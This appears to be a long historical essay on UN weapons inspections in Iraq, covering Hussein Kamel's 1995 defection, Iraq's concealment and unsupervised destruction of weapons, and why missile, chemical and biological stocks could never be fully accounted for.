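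On 8 August 1995 Hussein Kamel left Iraq for Jordan. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the general who had run the weapons programmes, so he could have told the inspectors almost anything about them. To pre-empt him, the Iraqi government claimed that Kamel had been hiding information from UNSCOM and the IAEA, apparently without its knowledge, and gave them a large store of documents from a chicken farm that it said was his.

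According to Tucker, UNSCOM received some 40 tons of documents, videotapes, photographs, computer diskettes, technical drawings and banned hardware from the farm, all in crates inside a chicken house. UNMOVIC identifies the place as the Haidar farm. In 2007 UNMOVIC staff were still using the papers for their history of the programmes.

Iraq also withdrew the declaration on biological weapons that it had submitted that same month. It now admitted to a much larger programme and said it had put biological agents into weapons, including 157 aerial bombs by its later count. It acknowledged it had got further in building its own long-range missiles than it had claimed. The farm documents led to further disclosures about work on a nuclear bomb and the production of VX, an extremely poisonous nerve agent. Iraq dropped its threat to stop cooperating.

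Kamel talked to Ekéus in Amman. Tucker and Kelley both report that he refused to speak in front of UNSCOM's interpreter, whom he recognised as one of his own agents. Tucker writes that Kamel's testimony and the documents confirmed many of UNSCOM's suspicions about Iraq's pre-war programmes. Kamel went back to Baghdad in February 1996 and was killed.

After the defection, UNSCOM still had much to uncover about Iraq's VX programme. Iraq eventually declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes, but until UNSCOM's investigations forced an admission in May 1997, it denied that some of its chemical equipment had been involved. It also insisted that it had never put VX into weapons. To test that claim, UNSCOM dug up fragments of missile warheads where Iraq said it had secretly destroyed them, and sent samples to laboratories abroad. Chemists found traces of substances left behind when nerve agents, and VX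 in particular, break down. In October 1998 a panel of international experts concluded that these findings conflicted with Iraq's statement that it had never filled those warheads with chemical agents.

Sampling could also mislead the inspectors. On the nuclear side, Kelley writes, the IAEA contaminated several of its own samples, and the false results led to wrong accusations against Iraq. He thinks wiping surfaces for microscopic particles added little overall. Testing Iraq's rivers and other waterways was more useful, because the inspectors could use the results to show that Iraq was not secretly producing plutonium.

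### How much was due to the defection?

Iraq admitted to secret uranium enrichment in July 1991, to nuclear weapons research that October, and to an offensive biological programme on 1 July 1995, more than five weeks before Kamel defected. These dates count against the claim, sometimes made, that defectors rather than inspectors found Iraq's weapons programmes. An informant did help to identify the calutrons in 1991, but the inspectors still had to find them.

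The claim is much stronger for the size of the programmes and the weapons themselves. When Kamel left, Iraq was still denying that it had ever filled a biological weapon. UNSCOM wrote in 1999 that the farm documents and the disclosures that followed showed it had been "very substantially misled" for its first four years. It had misunderstood the programmes, and Iraq had continued some prohibited activities under UNSCOM's monitoring. There is little reason to doubt this admission, because although UNSCOM by then had an interest in stressing Iraqi deceit, it had none in revealing how well the deceit had worked.

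Without Kamel, UNSCOM probably would not have learned about the weapons soon. Iraq had claimed for almost four years to have done only "defensive research", and it could have claimed to have "a programme but no weapons" for as long. In July 1995, UNSCOM had no evidence that would obviously have forced Iraq to say more. Tucker writes that after 1992, inspectors on surprise visits repeatedly found nothing at suspected sites, partly because Iraqi intelligence had learned where they were going.

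But the defection was so valuable partly because UNSCOM was there to use it. Iraq handed over the documents because it expected Kamel to talk to inspectors who could check his claims and whose reports would affect sanctions. Tucker also suggests that by catching senior officials in lies, UNSCOM created tensions in the regime that may have contributed to Kamel's departure.

UNSCOM concluded that the farm held only certain categories of documents and that Iraq had kept others back. In November 1995, three months after the defection, Jordan intercepted a large shipment of advanced missile parts bound for Iraq. Iraq denied trying to buy them, but UNSCOM established that Iraqi authorities had been involved. It also recovered similar parts from the Tigris, where the Iraqis behind the purchase had allegedly dumped them.

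After 1995, UNSCOM wanted a document or physical remnant to back each important Iraqi claim. It also began to investigate how Iraq had hidden so much for so long.

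## How did Iraq conceal its programmes, and why did it go on?

Iraq decided in the spring of 1991 to declare some of its weapons and hide the rest. That summer, after inspectors caught it moving nuclear equipment, it secretly destroyed most of the weapons it had hidden, then lied about the destruction for years. UNSCOM's report of January 1999 gives the fullest account of how the hiding worked, though much of the report is inference. Most of the evidence about Iraq's motives emerged after the 2003 invasion, when American investigators could question Iraqi officials and read captured files.

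### The plan of spring 1991

After the war, Iraq's armed forces reported to the Presidency on the weapons they still had. A high-level committee then decided how much to disclose to UNSCOM. According to UNSCOM, the committee included Tariq Aziz, with whom the Commission's chairmen later had to negotiate.

The committee chose to surrender part of the existing stocks, mainly the least modern weapons, and to keep production equipment, raw materials and technical documents so that Iraq could revive the programmes when circumstances allowed. Iraq would understate its chemical programme and leave out the nerve agent VX. It would also hide how many missile warheads it had for chemical and biological agents, and its work on building its own long-range missiles, especially their engines and guidance systems. It would not admit to an offensive biological programme at all.

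UNSCOM deduced this plan from a range of evidence, including the false declarations themselves. This method is weak because almost any set of omissions can be made to look like a policy afterwards, but the deduction is supported by a progress report from Al Atheer, the nuclear weapons design centre, which Iraq handed over in August 1995. The report describes how the centre carried out the committee's instructions of April 1991. Staff had to clear away evidence of their real work, hide documents, alter the buildings, prepare cover stories and rehearse with mock inspections. They were reporting their achievements to their own side, so they had no obvious reason to invent such orders. The report covers only one site, but UNSCOM wrote that its inspectors had met the same practices throughout their work in Iraq.

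### The secret destruction

The original plan lasted about three months. In late June 1991 nuclear inspectors photographed the calutron parts that Iraq was trying to drive away, and the committee then decided to destroy some of what it had hidden. UNSCOM called this "unilateral destruction" because Iraq did it without the international supervision that Resolution 687 required. Iraqi crews blew up weapons and buried the remains. They also melted down weapons and components so that nobody could identify or count them later.

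The CIA eventually reached a similar view of the decision. In January 2006 it completed an internal review of its mistakes, *Misreading Intentions*, which the National Security Archive (2012), a research group at George Washington University, later obtained on request. In a passage quoted by Time, the CIA judged that Iraq's leaders "appear to have panicked" when the inspections proved more intrusive than they had expected.

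Panic may explain why Iraq destroyed the weapons in haste, but not why it had no records of the destruction. Iraq told UNSCOM that it had kept none because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". This may well be true, but a government that planned to tell the inspectors about the weapons would have expected them to ask what had happened to them. Iraq could expect to need no proof only if it never meant to admit that the weapons had existed.

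For about nine months, Iraq did not disclose that it had destroyed weapons without supervision. It admitted this in March 1992, but only after UNSCOM had indicated that it had evidence of weapons left over from the supervised destruction. UNSCOM examined what remained and found it partly consistent with the programmes as Iraq then described them. The Commission did not realise at the time that Iraq had used the unsupervised destruction to hide evidence of what it was keeping.

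### False trails

Iraq planted misleading evidence in some of the places where it said it had destroyed warheads for chemical and biological agents, scattering unrelated parts so that an UNSCOM team would think everything was accounted for. It also hid banned equipment. Before the first inspectors arrived in 1991, it packed 197 pieces of glass production equipment from its main chemical weapons plant into shipping containers, which it moved between sites in Baghdad until 1996. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of the equipment in 1997.

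The best-documented diversion involved Major Izzadine al-Majid of the Special Republican Guard. In July 1991 his superiors ordered him to receive a shipment of missile production equipment and critical components that Iraq had held back from the secret destruction. He hid it at a private villa in Abu Ghraib, a western suburb of Baghdad. The Guard collected it in March 1992, the month Iraq admitted the destruction, and moved it elsewhere. Iraq declared none of this, and UNSCOM learned of it from the major and others who had taken part.

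UNSCOM then investigated where the diverted material had come from. Iraq said that some of it had been at a remote site called al Alam, to which it had sent ten vehicles carrying missile items in July 1991. Aerial images from that period showed more than a hundred vehicles there. UNSCOM asked for checkpoint records and vehicle logs, but Iraq said it had none. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying, so the other ninety or so prove little by themselves. But in July 1998 Iraqi officials conceded that they had misled UNSCOM for the previous two years about the destruction of parts for Iraq's own missile engines.

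Some of the lies had no apparent purpose. Until August 1997 Iraq maintained that it had destroyed its missile launchers in July 1991. When UNSCOM checked the images and found that this had not happened, Iraq changed the date to October and gave no credible reason for having used the wrong date for six years. Iraq also said it had destroyed 15 biological warheads all at once in July 1991. After consulting experts, UNSCOM concluded that the fragments did not fit this account and that Iraq had kept some of the warheads longer.

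### Who did the hiding

After August 1995, UNSCOM began to investigate the concealment as well as the weapons. It first asked what skills concealment required. Hiding production equipment took technical knowledge, which pointed to the Military Industrialization Commission, the agency that had run the weapons programmes. Iraq acknowledged that agency's role. Secret purchases abroad required front companies, which Iraq's General Intelligence Service, the Mukhabarat, had run in the 1980s. UNSCOM found direct evidence of the service's involvement when it discovered Iraq importing missile gyroscopes and test equipment in 1995.

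According to UNSCOM, the Special Republican Guard transported the hidden items. The Guard's vehicles appeared in images of nuclear equipment being moved in 1991, and the Guard also ran the villa operation. UNSCOM believed that the Special Security Organization (SSO) directed the whole effort. The manager of the chicken farm where Iraq revealed its hidden documents said that SSO officers had seized the farm about ten days before inspectors saw it. By the time of UNSCOM's 1999 report, several sources had also told it that a small committee under Saddam Hussein's secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud, controlled a unit that moved and guarded hidden items. They said that the SSO helped to run the unit and watched the inspectors.

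The evidence of concealment is strong for the years up to 1995, because it comes from participants, recovered equipment and Iraqi documents. For later years, UNSCOM relied more on how Iraq reacted to inspections. During standoffs in June 1996, an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft photographed vehicles moving at SSO and Special Republican Guard sites next to presidential areas. Teams that got inside such places often found files missing, rooms cleared and computers wiped, though in September 1997 one team obtained an SSO document about dual-use biological work.

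UNSCOM took these reactions as evidence that concealment was continuing. They show that Iraq was keeping things from the inspectors. But the SSO and the Special Republican Guard also protected Saddam Hussein, so they would have had reasons to clear a room before foreigners entered, even if it held nothing about weapons. UNSCOM itself wrote that friction over such places was "in some ways understandable".

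Iraq said that all concealment had ended in 1995 but gave no documents to support this, and it would discuss the subject only if UNSCOM could prove otherwise. In 1999 UNSCOM admitted that it still did not know what Iraq's false statements about the destruction meant.

### What later evidence changed

The searches after the 2003 invasion found no hidden arsenal. In January 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005), the CIA revised its judgment and concluded that Iraq "probably did not pursue chemical warfare efforts after 1991". A year later, in *Misreading Intentions*, the CIA also accepted that most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 had been accurate. The passage is quoted in *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012), *Foreign Policy*'s introduction to the document.

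The CIA attributed the change to Hussein Kamel's defection. Iraq's leaders feared he would reveal whatever they had not declared. They decided they could not keep up both widespread deception and extensive weapons programmes under sanctions, and turned to disclosure and better cooperation. If this is right, UNSCOM had understood the concealment of 1991–1995 well, but was wrong to suspect that Iraq was still hiding weapons after that.

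Iraq kept lying after 1995 about VX, its launchers and its missile engine parts, but these lies were about what it had once made and how it had disposed of it. UNSCOM suspected that they hid weapons Iraq still had, because Iraq's lies before 1995 usually did. The suspicion was reasonable but mistaken. The CIA observed of its own analysts that once someone has proved to be a skilled deceiver, that knowledge heavily influences every later judgment about them.

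There is less agreement about when the programmes themselves ended. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, the abstract of a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, dates their end to shortly after the destruction of summer 1991. According to the CIA, Iraq tried to keep extensive programmes until Kamel left. The two accounts may differ partly because they define "programme" differently. Iraq could have stopped making weapons in 1991 and still kept equipment and documents for making them later. The glassware in the shipping containers and the missile parts at the villa suggest that it did, at least for a time.

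### Why keep obstructing?

The best explanation for Iraq's concealment in the early years is that it hoped to rebuild its weapons programmes. A government that had given up on the weapons would have had little reason to keep production equipment and technical documents. According to the National Security Archive's (2013) summary of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, the group saw grand ambitions behind Iraq's weapons policies but thought that Saddam Hussein's main motives were survival and rivalry with neighbouring states. Saddam also seems to have expected to get away with the concealment. Pincus (2012), writing in the *Washington Post* about the CIA review, notes that Saddam badly misjudged both the inspectors' abilities and the response from the United States and its allies.

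This explanation works less well after 1995. A government that wanted to rebuild its arsenal needed sanctions to end, and obstructing the inspectors kept them in place. Such a government might still have protected some documents and expertise for later, but it had little to gain from lying about when it blew up its launchers.

After his capture in December 2003, Saddam gave the FBI a different reason, saying he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran uncertain and so deter an attack. The fear was real enough after eight years of war. Uncertainty could also have been useful inside Iraq, since Kurds who had survived the regime's gas attacks had good reason to take the threat seriously.

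But from March 1992 Iraq's official position was that it had destroyed its weapons, and in August 1998 it demanded that UNSCOM certify this. Certification would have ended the bluff that it still had them. Saddam may have hoped that the Security Council would believe him while Iran did not, but that would have been very difficult to achieve. He also gave this explanation as a prisoner, after losing power, and a plan to fool Iran made him look better than a series of blunders did. Wanting to deter Iran may have made him less eager to clear up the doubts, but it probably wasn't why the obstruction continued.

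Saddam's personal safety better explains why Iraq blocked inspectors at the gates. The CIA review blamed analysts for focusing on weapons and neglecting what else "a paranoid dictatorship" would want to protect, including its security, reputation and status. To investigate the concealment, UNSCOM had to inspect the SSO and the Special Republican Guard, whose files and routines could also help someone trying to kill or overthrow Saddam. Some of the inspectors were on loan from governments that wanted him gone, and in October 1998 President Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made support for the Iraqi opposition American law. Iraq could have kept inspectors out of SSO and Guard buildings even if it had nothing left to hide about weapons. But Saddam's safety does not explain the planted warhead parts or the false dates.

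### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) offers an explanation that also covers those lies. She argues that from 1991 to 2003 Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to reveal when neither honesty nor denial was likely to end sanctions. UNSCOM could not close the file while Iraq kept denying something, but admitting it showed that the previous declaration had been false and gave the inspectors reason to ask what else was missing. A partial confession also brought no relief from the oil embargo.

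Iraq's admissions about biological weapons and the papers from the chicken farm, both in the summer of 1995, were by far its largest disclosure. UNSCOM responded by trusting Iraq less and demanding more proof. It had good reasons, but an Iraqi official could reasonably have concluded that telling the truth had made things worse.

The CIA review supports part of this argument. It found that some of Iraq's moves towards openness were "clumsy but genuine", but that outsiders saw them as confirming that Iraq was able and willing to hide evidence. An official who handed over a document that Iraq had said did not exist was cooperating, but was also proving that Iraq had lied.

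However, the dilemma does not explain why Iraq began lying. In April 1991 Iraq had no false declarations to protect. It could have listed everything, and the inspectors would have had much less reason to doubt it afterwards. Iraq's leaders created the dilemma themselves by hiding weapons and then destroying them without records. Iraq never made a complete disclosure backed by documents, so nobody knows whether the Council would have punished honesty or lifted the embargo in return.

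### Orders and officials

Braut-Hegghammer also argues that Saddam had trouble getting his officials to carry out his policy. Political scientists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a leader depends on subordinates who have their own interests and know things he does not. According to the seminar abstract, Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors in August 1995, but Iraqi officials still behaved as if they had something to hide.

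An official who had signed a false declaration or hidden a crate of documents could not know whether the new order would last, or whether he would be punished later for what he gave away. Hussein Kamel's killing in February 1996 was a further reason to worry. Disagreement also continued at higher levels. Braut-Hegghammer has found that in the months before the 2003 war, people within the Iraqi state were still arguing about what to disclose and deny.

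This argument needs some care because it resembles the Iraqi government's excuse in 1995, when it blamed Kamel for hiding things without its knowledge. The early concealment was clearly policy. Major al-Majid took the missile equipment to the villa on orders, and the staff at Al Atheer were also following orders. Poor control is a more believable explanation for the years after 1995, when the orders had changed but many of the same people were still in place.

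There is some independent evidence that officials did not always obey orders. During the 2003 war, many Iraqi intelligence officers disobeyed direct orders to carry out attacks, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006). But their behaviour as the regime collapsed is a poor guide to how they behaved in 1996. The monitoring plan also required Iraq to pass a law within thirty days banning all work on prohibited weapons, with criminal penalties. Passing it would have been a simple way for Saddam to show every official and scientist where the government stood, but Iraq had still not done so in January 1999.

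Saddam may also have thought that Washington already knew his weapons were gone. According to *The CIA misread Saddam*, an October 2004 report in The Vindicator, an American newspaper, he believed the CIA was far better at spying than it was, and he tried through intermediaries to improve relations with the United States. If he assumed the CIA already knew, he would probably have taken the demands for more proof as a pretext and seen little point in making his officials search for it.

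## Why could Iraq's weapons never be fully accounted for?

UNSCOM could account for a weapon if somebody outside Iraq had recorded its delivery and Iraq had left enough of it to identify. Iraq's imported missiles met both conditions, and in November 1997 the Commission's members were satisfied that they had accounted for 817 of the 819. The disputed chemical weapons and almost the whole biological programme met neither condition, because Iraq had made or filled these weapons itself and had secretly melted, blown up or poured away many of them in 1991. Without reliable records, more inspections could not establish how many there had been.

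### How a material balance works

UNSCOM's main method was the material balance, which works like a set of accounts. One side lists everything Iraq imported or made, and the other lists everything it used, destroyed or handed over. In its simplest form:

items still held = items acquired − items used − items destroyed

UNSCOM called this approach the "cornerstone" of its verification work and held Iraq responsible for supplying the evidence on both sides.

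The balance is usually a small difference between large numbers, so small errors in those numbers matter a great deal. Iraq said, for example, that it had used or disposed of about 100,000 filled chemical munitions between 1982 and 1988. A 1 per cent error in that figure would put the balance off by about a thousand weapons, either by including weapons that did not exist or by missing ones that did. UNSCOM could not confirm the figure, and in many cases it also had to start from totals that Iraq had declared and nobody else had checked.

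### The imported missiles

Iraq declared that it had imported 819 long-range missiles. UNSCOM's account of them runs as follows.

| What happened to the missiles | Number | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the Iran–Iraq War | 516 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for some launches |
| Used in tests, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for some launches |
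| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for nearly all launches |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | UNSCOM inspectors watched |
| Destroyed secretly, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents; engine remains from 83 missiles |
| **Total** | **819** | |

The 85 missiles that Iraq had destroyed in secret were the hardest to check. Inspectors dug up the remains in 1996 and 1997, analysed them in laboratories and identified engines from 83 of the missiles, which left two of Iraq's 819 unaccounted for.

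They could do this because the foreign supplier had given UNSCOM its delivery data and the serial numbers of engines and other components. UNSCOM therefore no longer had to take Iraq's word for the size of the arsenal. Iraq also could not easily count one wrecked engine as two, or pass off an engine it had made itself as an imported one. UNSCOM looked into reports that Iraq had bought Scuds from a second supplier but had no evidence to confirm them.

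UNSCOM still could not fully verify the figure of 817. Nearly two thirds of the missiles had been fired at Iran, and for many of those launches UNSCOM had only Iraqi paperwork. For the Gulf War launches, Iraq's data differed from other sources on a small number of missiles. In choosing the words "effectively accounted for", the Commission's members were judging that the remaining doubts were too small to matter.

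### The missiles Iraq built itself

In late 1995 Iraq gave UNSCOM an inventory of the missiles it had secretly destroyed. Besides the 85 imported ones, it listed seven that Iraq had built. Iraq said these were training missiles, or just engines, that it had given to the army. UNSCOM found no trace of them at the destruction sites, and no foreign supplier could say how many there had been or what numbers they carried.

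Seven missiles were few compared with 817, but they raised the question of whether Iraq could make its own. Iraq had told its factories in 1988 to plan for a thousand, but it maintained that it had not produced a working missile by January 1991. In July 1998 a team of international experts concluded that by the end of 1990 Iraq could assemble a limited number of engines but not gyroscopes, which a missile needs for guidance. This made a hidden production line unlikely, though Iraq had kept some imported gyroscopes until late 1995 and could have fitted them to a few missiles.

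UNSCOM tried to settle the question by accounting for engine parts. Inspectors dug where Iraq said it had buried them and found far fewer than its lists showed. Iraq then said it had dug up most of the parts in 1992 and melted them. When the melted metal also fell short, Iraq said it had thrown the missing parts into rivers. In July 1998 inspectors recovered 300–400 kilograms from the rivers, out of the two tonnes Iraq had declared.

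By then UNSCOM had given up counting parts and was weighing metal instead. Iraq claimed to have melted 77 tonnes of engine parts and tools, and presented 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes. The foundries had been melting other things at the same time, and only 24 of the ingots showed any sign of engine parts. UNSCOM could not work out the number of engines from such evidence.

Two other missile questions remained open. Inspectors had not found the remains of about 50 conventional warheads, half imported and half Iraqi-made, although they had surveyed and excavated every site that Iraq named. Iraq also had no documents showing that it had destroyed 137 tonnes of fuel and 407 tonnes of oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn. Both liquids were useful only in the banned missiles, so UNSCOM reasoned that if Iraq had kept them, it had probably kept missiles too.

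Iraq's propellant figures matched its missile figures, but partly because of how they were calculated. Iraq had declared about one tonne of fuel for each imported missile, and the 157 tonnes it said it had left in 1991 roughly matched its 133 remaining missiles. But most of the consumption figure was based on how much fuel a missile needs to fly. UNSCOM told the Council in October 1998 that it believed Iraq had an inventory that would settle the matter at once (*Report of the Executive Chairman on the Activities of the Special Commission*, 1998), but Iraq refused to discuss propellant at all.

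### The chemical account

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 411 of the 412.5 tonnes of bulk chemical agent that Iraq said it still had in January 1991. The chemical dispute was therefore about what Iraq had not handed over. UNSCOM's confidence depended largely on how Iraq said it had lost or destroyed each item. UNSCOM's *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme*, an annex to its January 1999 report, claims high confidence about what Iraq had presented to inspectors, some confidence about what coalition bombs had destroyed, and less about what Iraq had destroyed in secret.

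Iraq declared, for example, that in 1991 it had secretly destroyed 26,500 empty rockets intended for chemical agent. It had blown up 11,500 of them, and UNSCOM accepted this after seeing the wreckage. It said it had melted the other 15,000. Iraq may have been equally truthful about these, but UNSCOM listed them as unaccounted for because inspectors could not tell from the ingots what had been melted.

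The missing mustard gas shells caused more alarm. Iraq said it had lost 550 filled artillery shells shortly after the Gulf War, and that nobody needed to look for them because the gas would have decayed. Inspectors then recovered a dozen similar shells from an old storage site. In April 1998 UNSCOM had some of them sampled and found that the mustard was still 94 to 97 per cent pure after seven years in extreme heat and cold. UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (April 1998) warned that such shells could be stored for decades.

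So Iraq was wrong about the chemistry, and UNSCOM was right to want an answer. But the 550 missing shells were not far above the errors in UNSCOM's own counts. Iraq had declared 13,000 other mustard shells, and inspectors counted 12,792 when they destroyed them. They also counted 425 more empty rockets than Iraq had declared among those that survived the war. UNSCOM attributed discrepancies of several hundred to the difficulty of counting large piles of weapons. If inspectors could miscount by a few hundred in peacetime, an army could have done the same in the chaos of a lost war.

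VX was harder still to account for. Iraq said it had made about 2.4 of its declared 3.9 tonnes in 1988 and the rest in 1990, but it could document only the earlier production. It said the programme had failed because the agent was impure and unstable, but UNSCOM thought Iraq had probably made VX in quantity. Foreign suppliers had not provided the information needed to check Iraq's purchases of several hundred tonnes of essential ingredients, so UNSCOM could not work out the most Iraq might have produced.

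Iraq also said it had disposed of 1.5 tonnes of VX by pouring it on the ground. Soil samples from the site contained a breakdown product of VX and a chemical used to stabilise it. This supported Iraq's account, but nobody could tell from the traces whether Iraq had dumped 1.5 tonnes or much less.

Laboratory analysis found traces of broken-down VX on missile warheads, which further damaged Iraq's credibility. At a meeting in Baghdad in July 1998, Iraq did not challenge the analysis but still insisted that it had never put VX into weapons. UNSCOM had by then identified the remains of 43 to 45 of the 45 chemical and biological warheads that Iraq said it had secretly destroyed. That count closely matched Iraq's declaration, but if Iraq was lying about what the warheads had contained, the inspectors had less reason to believe that there had been only 45.

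### Bombs and the Air Force document

The R-400 was an aerial bomb that could carry chemical or biological agent. Iraq said it had made 1,550 of them and had secretly destroyed about a thousand, including 157 filled with biological agents. Explosions had left about 500 too badly broken to count, so UNSCOM asked Iraq what had become of the bombs' parachute tail sections. Each bomb needed one, so the number of tails would set an upper limit on the number of bombs. Iraq provided the information in 1998, but cooperation broke down before inspectors could finish checking it.

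Even a perfect count of bomb tails would not have shown which bombs held anthrax. UNMOVIC (2004) describes one way to identify the biological version, most of which had an epoxy coating inside. *UN inspectors resume destroying Iraqi mustard shells, visit biological arms site* (UN News, 2003) reports that Iraq began digging up the remains again in February 2003 and that inspectors visited the site repeatedly. By then the fragments had been in the ground for more than eleven years.

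On 18 July 1998, inspectors at Iraqi Air Force headquarters found a document listing the chemical munitions the air force had used in the war with Iran. The chief inspector looked at it only briefly before an Iraqi official took it away. The figures implied that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared. In August, Tariq Aziz told UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, that Iraq would never hand over the document.

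The document's figures mattered because UNSCOM had calculated what Iraq should have had left in 1991 by subtracting the weapons Iraq said it had used. If Iraq had used 6,000 fewer, it might have had 6,000 more left, about twice the number of filled aerial bombs it had declared as surviving the war. UNSCOM wrote that this "invalidates the starting point" of its chemical accounting.

Iraq later gave UNMOVIC a copy of the Air Force's list, which put the number of chemical bombs dropped between 1983 and 1988 at 13,000, against the 19,500 that Iraq had claimed. A summary by the Project on Defense Alternatives, a think tank, gives the gap as 6,526. Iraq could have hidden bombs, but it could also have overstated how many it made, or the list could have been incomplete. By taking the document away, Iraq made hidden bombs seem the most likely explanation.

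### Why there was no biological balance

UNSCOM did not produce a balance for biological weapons because, as it explained in January 1999, there was "no firm basis for either side of such a balance". Iraq said it had destroyed the biological programme's records in 1991. It released more than a million pages after Hussein Kamel's defection, but these included only about 200 documents on the biological programme, many of them reprints from foreign scientific journals.

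Iraq therefore reconstructed its production figures partly from memory and partly by calculating how much agent it would have needed to fill the weapons it declared. Figures calculated from the declared weapons will match them whether or not the declaration is true. If Iraq had left out a hundred bombs, the calculation would also have left out the agent inside them.

International experts reviewed Iraq's biological declarations four times in eighteen months and rejected them each time. Iraq requested the fourth review, held in Baghdad in July 1998. The experts agreed to concentrate on weapons, agents and growth medium, and could not verify any part of the account. A week later a senior Iraqi official announced that Iraq had filled 16 missile warheads with anthrax and 5 with botulinum toxin. For three years the Iraqis who had done the work had said that 5 held anthrax and 16 held botulinum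 toxin. The official insisted that the totals for each agent would not change, but he offered no documents.

A complete accounting would also have been less useful for biological weapons than for missiles, because a small sample of anthrax can be grown into more with some growth medium. UNSCOM pointed out that Iraq still had the knowledge and industry to produce agent quickly and in volume. An exact account of what Iraq had in 1990 would not have removed that capability.

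### The priority issues of June 1998

By 1998 some members of the Security Council wanted to know what Iraq still had to do. UNSCOM was wary of giving them a definitive list. In its April report it argued that Iraq might satisfy only the listed items and keep quiet about anything UNSCOM had not thought of. A list would also move the burden of establishing the facts from Iraq to the inspectors.

In June UNSCOM nevertheless gave the Council a list of "priority issues", which concentrated on missing weapons and set aside matters such as research and production capacity. For missiles, the list covered warheads, propellant, the seven Iraqi-built missiles and the major parts for making more. The main chemical questions were the munitions, VX and the production equipment that Iraq had moved around Baghdad. For biological weapons, the priority was the entire programme, because UNSCOM had no reliable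 declaration from which to pick out smaller questions.

Iraq rejected the list and refused to discuss VX, propellant or concealment, but it agreed to six weeks of work on other items. UNSCOM reported important progress on missiles, especially warheads, and much less in other areas. In early August Butler proposed another four weeks to finish the missile and chemical questions. Aziz told him to report at once that Iraq had no banned weapons left, and the talks ended.

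Iraq had reason to doubt that resolving the priority issues on the list would be enough. UNSCOM later wrote that resolving all of them would greatly increase its confidence but would still not be a full accounting. If Iraq could not resolve them, UNSCOM would give more weight to the questions it had set aside. UNSCOM was being honest about what it did not know, but an Iraqi negotiator could fairly ask what Iraq had to do to finish.

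### From "unaccounted for" to "still held"

If a weapon was unaccounted for, Iraq might have kept it, destroyed it without proof, used it and recorded the use wrongly, or never made it. The material balance shows the same gap in all four cases. UNSCOM usually kept to the neutral term "unaccounted for", but in January 1999 it wrote that failure to settle the priority issues would "point to more ominous explanations".

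An observer needs other evidence to infer a hidden weapon from a gap in the accounting, and in Iraq's case this was mostly the state's behaviour. People reasoned that a state with nothing to hide would not obstruct inspectors. This argument is weaker the more often an innocent state would obstruct them anyway.

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has hidden weapons, and a 90 per cent chance that it would obstruct inspectors if it had them. The observer then sees the state obstruct inspectors.

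- If a state without weapons would obstruct with a probability of only 0.1, the new estimate is (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 90 per cent.
- If a state without weapons would obstruct with a probability of 0.7, the new estimate is (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 56 per cent.

The obstruction is the same in both cases, but in the second an observer can learn very little from it, because the state would probably have obstructed inspectors whether or not it had weapons.

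Iraq after 1995 was closer to the second case. Its security services guarded Saddam Hussein as well as any secrets about weapons, and officials who had lied earlier had reason to fear exposure. Inspectors could not learn much more from repeated obstruction either. Three independent acts of obstruction would raise the second estimate to 68 per cent, but if a state blocks three gates for the same reason, the second and third refusals add almost no evidence to the first.

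The gaps themselves were even weaker evidence, because a state that had melted its rockets without keeping records would be almost as likely to have gaps in its accounts as a state that had hidden them. A gap should therefore have barely changed an observer's estimate of whether Iraq was hiding weapons.

The estimate also depends on its starting point, and UNSCOM had good reason to be suspicious. Iraq had hidden a biological programme for four years, so an observer in 1996 could reasonably have started at 80 per cent. Obstruction would then raise the estimate to 84 per cent, even if innocent states obstruct often. But nearly all of that figure reflects Iraq's record before 1995, so it would be a mistake to treat later gaps and standoffs as new confirmation.

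### Was UNSCOM asking for proof of a negative?

Critics of UNSCOM's standard object that nobody can prove the absence of a weapon, because however many buildings inspectors search, it may be in another. According to UNSCOM, Aziz complained that the Commission rejected Iraq's claims out of bias and technical incompetence.

UNSCOM replied that its mandate did not allow it to accept "disarmament by declaration alone". Where banned weapons had existed, it had to confirm that they were gone. This demand was narrower than the objection implies, because UNSCOM was asking what had happened to particular weapons that Iraq admitted having had, and governments normally keep records of such things. Iraq had repeatedly said that documents did not exist, but later it produced them or inspectors found them. The Air Force document showed that as late as July 1998 Iraq still had detailed records on one of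 the disputed questions.

UNSCOM did not insist on a perfect accounting. It accepted one that covered 83 of 85 missile engines, and it treated gaps in lesser missile parts as secondary if the main components were accounted for. But it overstated its case when it claimed that all comparable arms control regimes routinely applied the same standard, because before 1991 the IAEA's safeguards inspectors had checked only what Iraq declared.

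The objection is much stronger where the evidence was permanently lost. UNSCOM conceded that it might never establish even a rough balance for missile guidance parts, because of how Iraq had destroyed them. The same was true of VX that had gone into the soil and rockets that had been melted into an ingot. Only documents could help account for these items. If Iraq really had none, that was its own fault, but this did not make the missing weapons any more likely to exist. UNSCOM needed a way to close questions that nobody could answer, perhaps by judging how much a missing item would add to Iraq's military strength and whether monitoring would detect its use. It made such judgments about missile parts but never agreed a general rule with the Council.

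Four more months of inspections in 2002–2003 did not complete the account of Iraq's weapons. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, and then reported that the list of unresolved issues "was not shortened". *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, which UNMOVIC produced in early March 2003, two weeks before the invasion, ran to 173 pages. More inspections could do little to resolve most of these issues, because they concerned what Iraqis had fired, melted or poured away twelve to twenty years earlier.

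## How did Iraq limit access to sites that the resolutions had opened?

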